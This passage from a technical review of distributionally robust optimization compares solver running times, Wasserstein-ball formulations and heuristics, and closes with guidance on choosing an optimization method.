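Their method searches over $\lambda$ and solves for $\theta$ at each value. To solve for $\theta$, it keeps a separate copy of every margin and repeats three steps: fit the coefficients by constrained least squares, adjust each copied margin separately, and update multipliers that pull the copies towards the true margins. They compared this method with an interior-point solver run through YALMIP, a MATLAB modelling tool, on a desktop with a 3.1 GHz processor and 16 GB of memory. The a1a and a9a data sets contain census records.

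| Data | Examples | Features | Interior-point solver | First-order method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 100 | 10 | 3.34 s | 0.08 s |
| Synthetic | 1,000 | 100 | 19.2 s | 0.38 s |
| Synthetic | 10,000 | 100 | 1,165 s | 1.37 s |
| a1a | 1,605 | 123 | 25.6 s | 2.93 s |
| a9a | 32,561 | 123 | 2,993 s | 7.08 s |

The a9a dataset has 20 times as many examples as a1a. The solver took 117 times as long on a9a as on a1a, while the first-order method took only 2.4 times as long. Some of the solver's time is fixed overhead, since it took 2.4 seconds even on 10 examples with three features. Li and colleagues report that their method also reached more accurate solutions in every test.

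Modelling label flips took extra effort but raised test accuracy on ten data sets by only 0.06 to 0.36 percentage points over the plain norm penalty, which is easy to handle with standard software. A follow-up paper, *Fast Epigraphical Projection-based Incremental Algorithms for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Support Vector Machine* (Li, Chen and So, 2020), also developed specialised algorithms, for support vector machines, because general-purpose solvers perform poorly on large problems.

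*Fast Distributionally Robust Learning with Variance Reduced Min-Max Optimization* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) makes the objective smooth by replacing each kinked term with a bounded variable that the algorithm maximises over. The best algorithm in the paper reshuffles the data before every pass. On every data set, it came within 0.001 of the optimal objective in at most 20 passes, ahead of all the baselines, including the 2019 method. The paper's other algorithm, which reduces the noise in the gradients, did worse than a simpler stochastic method on the a9a data set.

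Yu and colleagues counted passes over the data instead of seconds, and left out general-purpose solvers because the 2019 method had already beaten them. A count of passes doesn't include the time spent on projections and other steps, so multiplying the two studies' speed-ups would be wrong.

### Comparisons from 2024 to 2026

The choice of baseline can affect the reported speedup more than the new algorithm does. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (2024) compares a method built from repeated ridge regressions with two solvers called through CVXPY. With 10,000 parameters, the commercial solver MOSEK was 4.5 times as fast as CVXPY's default solver, and the ridge-regression method was about two and a half times as fast as MOSEK. A comparison with only the default solver would have shown the ridge-regression method to be 11 times as fast. With 30 parameters, all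 three took about the same time.

Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, extended this approach to a whole family of Wasserstein balls. If $b$ is the length of the coefficient vector and $r_i$ is the residual of example $i$, they prove that the worst-case squared error is

$$\max_{t\ge0}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(|r_i|+b\,t_i\big)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n t_i^a\le\delta^a$$

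where $t_i$ is the distance that input $i$ moves, $\delta$ is the radius and $a\ge2$ is the order of the Wasserstein distance. In the running example, with squared errors of 1, 2 and 4, $b=1$ and $\delta=\sqrt{0.1}$, the moves at $a=2$ are 0.207, 0.293 and 0.414. As $a$ goes to infinity, each input moves by 0.316, as in adversarial training.

They solved this problem with two methods. The first passes a min-max problem to general-purpose software. The second finds the moves by a one-dimensional search, updates a set of weights by formula, and fits a weighted ridge regression, repeating these steps until convergence. On a MacBook Air, both reached nearly identical robust losses and prediction errors, and the second was faster on larger samples. Because the results are so close, the running times can be compared directly, although the model had only ten features.

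Specialised methods also did well in control problems where the noise distribution is uncertain. *Optimality of Linear Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) compares MOSEK with a Frank-Wolfe algorithm for both Wasserstein and KL sets, and the Frank-Wolfe algorithm was faster at every planning horizon.

Solving a robust problem can be slow even with very little data. In *Moment Relaxations for Data-Driven Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025), a problem with 10 samples took 8.4 seconds at a radius of zero and 402 seconds at a radius of 0.01. With 30 samples, the time rose from 13.8 seconds at a radius of zero to 934 seconds at a radius of 0.006.

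A loss with many linear pieces can make a solver run out of memory even when there are few samples. In *A Shrinkage Path Heuristic for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Meng, Cory-Wright and Wiesemann (2026) planned orders for up to 20 items from only 15 demand samples. Each item can be over- or understocked, so the loss for $n$ items has $2^n$ linear pieces. At 20 items this gives nearly 16 million combinations of sample and piece, and solving the exact program required more than the 64 GB of memory available. A cutting-plane method could still solve the 20-item problem, and on smaller problems it found the same solutions as the exact program.

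The paper's own heuristic avoids solving the robust problem. It computes the ordinary solution and the solution for the worst single outcome, then uses cross-validation to choose a point on the line between them. If the ordinary order for an item is 2 units and the order for the worst outcome is 6, a quarter of the way along the line gives 3. The heuristic was about 1,000 times as fast as either Wasserstein method or Sinkhorn DRO, and it achieved 85 to 110 per cent of the Wasserstein method's median improvement over ordinary optimisation. On a second task, scheduling appointments, it achieved 45 to 70 per cent.

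### What running times leave out

When two methods solve the same convex problem to the same accuracy, the faster one is better. Methods for neural networks are harder to compare, because nobody knows the true worst-case loss when the adversary moves the inputs. A method that stops searching for the worst case early takes less time and reports a lower worst-case loss, so it can look better on both measures while protecting the model less.

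The appointment experiment has this problem too, although it uses no neural network. Its loss is convex in the uncertain durations, so finding the worst durations is NP-hard in general. Meng and colleagues approximate the worst case by searching from several starting points, even in the cutting-plane method they use as their exact benchmark. The running times don't measure how often this search misses the worst case.

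A better comparison would freeze each trained model and attack it with the same, much stronger search. Any higher loss this search finds within the same ambiguity set is one the training search missed.

### Choosing a method

These five questions narrow the choice:

| Question | If yes | If no | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the inner problem concave in what the adversary controls? | A local search is reliable | Look for a closed form or finite dual; otherwise search heuristically | A local maximum may not be the worst case |
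| Is a closed form known? | Use it | Solve numerically or dualise | A formula removes the inner search |
| Do both levels share an objective? | Hold the worst case fixed in the gradient | Use a grid for one or two outer variables; for many, use a hyper-gradient or value-function penalty | The implicit term vanishes only with a shared objective |
| Is the model convex and the data set small enough for a solver? | Solve the dual program | Use a first-order method | A solver can certify its answer, but its time and memory grow quickly |
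| Is the worst-case distribution or an upper bound required? | For the distribution, use closed-form weights or solver multipliers; for the bound, use a feasible dual solution | Choose the fastest adequate method | An unfinished search underestimates the worst case |

A known closed form settles the inner problem even if the answer to the first question is no. Concavity can also depend on how one describes the adversary's choice. In the regression problem of Stefansson and colleagues, the squared error is convex in the distance $t$ that an input moves. In terms of the transport cost $u=t^a$, however, it is

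$$r^2+2|r|b\,u^{1/a}+b^2u^{2/a}$$

which is concave for $a\ge2$. A one-dimensional search therefore finds the true maximum.

When a neural network is trained on reweighted examples, the inner problem is concave and has a known solution, but a convex solver can't train the network. The practical choice is to compute the weights on each batch, hold them fixed and take an ordinary gradient step. Levy and colleagues provide a PyTorch layer for CVaR and chi-squared objectives, and using it takes three extra lines in a training loop.

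Liu and colleagues classify all robust training of neural networks as approximate. With reweighting, the approximation comes from training the network and using small batches. Once training ends, one pass over the full training set gives the losses, and the formula then gives the exact worst-case weights and loss for that network. These weights are also the worst-case distribution an auditor might ask for.

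**A small linear model under a Wasserstein ball.** When inputs are unbounded and labels are fixed, the inner problem has a closed form for logistic regression and for squared error with a squared transport cost, so neither needs a general-purpose solver. A solver becomes useful when labels can flip, or when the loss is piecewise linear and the inputs are bounded.

The 2019 timings suggest that a solver is convenient for a few thousand examples and slow for tens of thousands. Creating the constraints in one expression and trying a second solver are worth doing before switching to a specialised method, since these changes alone gave speed-ups by factors of 14 and 4.5 in the tests above. If an upper bound on the loss is needed, a feasible solution of the dual program gives one.

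When a network faces perturbed inputs, the inner problem is generally not concave, and no closed form is known. *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) notes more generally that Wasserstein problems are hard to solve outside special combinations of loss and transport cost. If the perturbed inputs maximise the training loss, the algorithm can still treat them as fixed when computing the gradient, so the difficulty is finding them.

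One option is gradient ascent, which is reliable if a large enough penalty makes the search concave. Another is entropic smoothing with sampled inputs. *Entropic smoothing and gradient approximation for Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization* (2025) studies how the smoothed objective approaches the original one and gives algorithms that reduce the smoothing during training.

Sampling also takes time and memory. With a batch of 128 images and ten samples for each, the network processes 1,280 inputs per step. *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Constrained Optimization* (Villuendas, Besançon and Malick, 2026) uses the same kind of smoothing for planning problems. One of these problems is choosing connections in a network of 50 points, where a full gradient with 100 training cases and ten samples for each would need about 122 million numbers per iteration.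 The paper uses small batches to avoid this.

For a safety claim, gradient ascent is enough only if the search is provably concave over the whole region the adversary can reach.

When the radius is tuned on validation data, the two levels have different objectives. But a grid search over a single radius avoids the hyper-gradient, and each training run can still hold its own worst case fixed.

The speed of a single fit matters because tuning requires many fits. Meng and colleagues tried 31 radii with five-fold cross-validation, which takes 155 fits. Sinkhorn DRO has two settings to tune, and their grid for it required 1,540 fits. If each fit took as long as the 2019 runs on the a9a dataset, 155 fits would take 5.4 days with the interior-point solver and 18 minutes with the first-order method.

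The validation data should also contain the kind of shift the model will face. If they resemble the training data, tuning tends to favour a small radius, because ordinary training already does well on such data.
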